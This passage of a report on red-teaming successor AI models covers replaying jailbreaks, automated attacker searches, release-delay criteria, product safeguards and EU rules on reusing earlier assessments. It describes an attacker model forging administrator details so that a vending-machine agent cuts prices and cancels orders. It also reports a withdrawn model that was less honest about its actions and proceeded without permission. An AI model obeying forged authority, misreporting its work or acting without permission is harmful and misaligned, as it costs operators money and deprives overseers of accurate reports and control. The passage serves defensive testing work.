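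If those 2,638 attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.11% with 95% confidence. But they came in 100 chains, with each attempt in a chain building on the one before. Counting each chain as a single test gives a weaker conclusion, that fewer than about 3% of such chains would succeed. Both limits apply only to this attacker.

The human testers, who impersonated coworkers and posed as marketplace websites and other agents, did find problems. Most attempts to extract data failed, but the testers showed that OpenAI needed to tighten how dots disclose sensitive information and when they ask for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested some of the scenarios. It acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain, but judged the release appropriate because the attacks were hard to reproduce and usually took a lot of preparation. The human and GPT-Red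 results together show why a developer needs more than one kind of attacker, though they don't establish that people were better attackers, because OpenAI does not report whether GPT-Red's clean runs came before or after the policy change.

### In what order to test, and when to delay

A sensible order starts with the cheapest tests and saves the ones that lose value with use:

1. Replay all saved attacks on the successor, including those that failed on the predecessor.
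2. Run a fresh search with the same attacker on both models, with the same judge and budget.
3. Retrain the attacker on the successor and search again.
4. Attack the full product in every configuration that customers will receive.
5. Bring in the held-out attacker, against the model alone and against the product.

The test with the held-out attacker comes last because the attacker is new only the first time it is used. Every fix made after that test is also a minor update, so the developer should then repeat the replay.

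A minor update with no new inputs may need only a replay, a short fresh search and a check of the product. A retrained model needs all five steps. A model with new inputs or tools needs those steps plus new scenarios for each new place where an outsider can put text.

"Somebody broke it" can't be the criterion for delaying a release. Participants in the Gray Swan competition broke all 13 models, so that rule would block everything. More useful criteria compare the successor with its predecessor and consider how much harm an attack could do. Four results would justify a delay:

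- Old attacks work more often on the successor than on the predecessor. Replay normally favours the newer model, so this is a clear sign of lost protection.
- A fresh search breaks clearly more scenarios than it does on the predecessor. With 100 scenarios, a rise from 30 to 35 could easily be chance, but a rise from 30 to 45 probably isn't.
- Any attacker gets through the full product to an outcome the developer had classed as severe before testing, such as a working exploit or a payment to a stranger.
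- The release has an input or tool that nobody has attacked yet.

The developer should set these limits before seeing the results, because a team close to launch will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss bad ones.

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month earlier, for reasons unrelated to attackers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account, in which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new model was less honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain said it had improved on "model laziness". OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for later releases.

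After GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol lost some jailbreak resistance, OpenAI adjusted their refusals and released the models in November. Stricter refusals are a quick remedy, but they can also block legitimate requests, and they don't remove whatever made the jailbreaks work. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for reporting the regression plainly but thinks it is only partly mitigated.

### What developers do now

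Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material regressions. It found working jailbreaks only through new searches, so it would have missed them if it had stopped after the replay.

One part of this automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 23 years of work for a single Nvidia A100 chip. That figure covers only the replies of the model under attack, not the computing power used by the attackers. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make finding them require a lot of resources.

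Four private firms also tried to jailbreak Astra together with its safeguards. OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt, which ordinary customers don't learn. An attack counted only if it got help that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model able to do the task well, which the testers checked on the ExploitBench hacking benchmark. None of the firms found a jailbreak that counted, but OpenAI's own testers, who had more access, found new ones. Whether an outside firm finds a jailbreak therefore depends on its access as well as its skill.

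Anthropic compares new Claude models with their predecessors using both adaptive attackers and Gray Swan's outside benchmark, so its comparisons cover several rows of the evidence table. Google DeepMind runs the same attackers on old and new versions of Gemini, which is also the right basis for a comparison, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's result in the Gray Swan competition showed that testing only with a developer's own attackers is not enough.

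OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a new release process with three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. The company evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model needs a safety review to advance. OpenAI now writes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case would be a good place to state which of the predecessor's results the company still relies on, and why.

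For smaller releases, OpenAI often adds to an earlier document instead of writing a new one. Its *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card. Customers who read an addendum should check which attack tests OpenAI repeated, since the system card for the August models of GPT-5.6 reported no attack tests with GPT-Red.

### The model and the product

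Most published attack success rates describe a model on its own, but customers use the model within a product that has other safeguards. OpenAI's products have classifiers that scan conversations, monitors that can pause an agent, and stricter limits for accounts the company considers risky. These safeguards can make a vulnerable model much safer to use.

But the safeguards don't automatically carry over to the next model. One of OpenAI's classifiers reads the model's internal activations for signs of harmful content. Activations differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train and tune this classifier separately for each model.

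A safeguard's benefit can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but no attacker. It counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, then repeated the test with a confirmation policy.

| Model | Unintended outcomes without the policy | Unintended outcomes with the policy |
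|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's failures but barely affected Astra's. A developer that assumed the same benefit for both models would have overestimated how much the policy protects Astra. Astra still did better overall, because the model itself had improved.

The same model can also behave very differently in two configurations. OpenAI gives approved security professionals a version of Astra called Daybreak Blue, which refuses less often. On a set of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept exploits, ordinary Astra completed 2.4% and Daybreak Blue completed 92%. These are legitimate tasks for defenders, but an attacker who hijacked an approved account would get the more permissive version. OpenAI would therefore learn little about that risk from a jailbreak test of the ordinary product. Safeguards can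 also differ by interface. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned actions does not run on Astra in one of its interfaces for software developers.

The best evidence that attacks can reach a real product comes from a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, built the agent that runs it. The agent talks with customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders new products. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation for testing messages. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the minimum allowed; to make the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50; and to cancel another customer's order.

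GPT-Red met all three goals on the live system. Its attack included forged details that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

This is one small system, and GPT-Red had a simulation that most outsiders would have to build for themselves. But attacks it practised on a copy of this product worked on the original, whereas few of Mitra's attacks carried over from one Gemma generation to another. A developer should therefore treat an attack that succeeds in a realistic simulation as likely to work on the live product.

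The vending machine also shows that safeguards outside the model can limit an attack. The agent appears to have accepted a claim of authority in a message. If ordinary software had checked who sent the message and kept administrator commands separate, a forged claim should have failed whichever model was running. The $0.50 minimum price also limited the damage, but GPT-Red aimed for that price and did not try to get below it, so the test doesn't show whether the limit would have held.

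### Rules on relying on an earlier assessment

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The Code lets a developer carry some evidence over to a new model if that model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks).

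An older model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- The developer released it before the Code's publication, or took it through the Code's full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
- Nobody has other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

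The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer may disregard tiny differences and small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

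The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error. If the new model qualifies, the developer can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

These conditions would rule out the comparison for a clearly more capable successor. For instance, a developer could not use a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol to judge GPT-6 Astra's cyberattack risk, because Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges in a reverse-engineering benchmark and Sol solved 68.7%. A new tool could also rule out the comparison. The exemption therefore best fits minor updates and cheaper models.

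The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Act set August 2, 2026 as the start of the European Commission's power to enforce them. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of its safety and security framework under the Code. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

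OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires an assessment of every new frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as publishing its weights, if they make earlier reports no longer applicable. The framework's two thresholds are High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open up new ones. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also planned automated tests for models it updates without full retraining. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

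OpenAI used results from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to decide which capability tests to run on GPT-6 Luna. Luna scored below Sol on all four biology tests for High capability, so OpenAI did not run the separate tests for Critical capability. This is reasonable for capability, since a model that does worse on the easier tests is unlikely to pass the harder ones. OpenAI did not apply the same reasoning to attacks, and ran the jailbreak and prompt injection tests on Luna itself.

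The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full reassessment if a new model had at least four times the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last model assessed, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must discuss how that model changes the analysis.

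Both companies' rules trigger repeat assessments mainly when a model's capabilities increase. But a model's resistance to attack can fall without such an increase, for example when further training weakens its refusals, and the rules don't guarantee that a developer will notice. A simple addition would be to repeat the attack tests whenever the weights, safeguards or inputs change, even if capability scores stay the same.

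### Can a highly vulnerable predecessor be the reference model?

A vulnerable predecessor could sometimes qualify as a reference model under the EU Code. The Code sets no disqualifying attack success rate because the criterion is whether the systemic risk is acceptable. A less capable model might be easy to jailbreak but know too little to help with a biological weapon. Strong safeguards might also keep the risk from a more capable model acceptable. An attack that makes an agent leak one user's emails is serious for that user but is not a large-scale risk of the kind the Code covers.

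GPT-5.1 could not qualify through the easier route because OpenAI released it after the Code's publication, so it would need a full assessment with an acceptable result. Later evidence such as GPT-Red's attacks might give the company reasonable grounds to doubt that result, particularly if the attacks got the model to help with cyberattacks or weapons. How the AI Office would treat such a case is uncertain.

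Even if the rules allow it, a vulnerable predecessor is a poor standard of safety. A standard of "no worse than GPT-5.1" would permit a successor that GPT-Red breaks in 84% of scenarios. A developer should instead set a limit on the attack success rate against the successor, or compare the successor with the developer's most robust model.

The vulnerable predecessor is more useful for checking that a test works. Medical laboratories run a known positive sample alongside patients' samples and discard the batch if the known positive comes back negative. A developer could likewise include the predecessor in every attack test. Suppose an attacker that once broke 84 of 100 scenarios on the predecessor now breaks 20, with the same budget and judge. Something has probably gone wrong with the attacker, the scenarios or the scoring, and a rate of 5 in 100 on the successor would be weak evidence that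 the successor is robust. If the attacker again breaks about 84 on the predecessor, the successor's rate is a real result, at least for that attacker.
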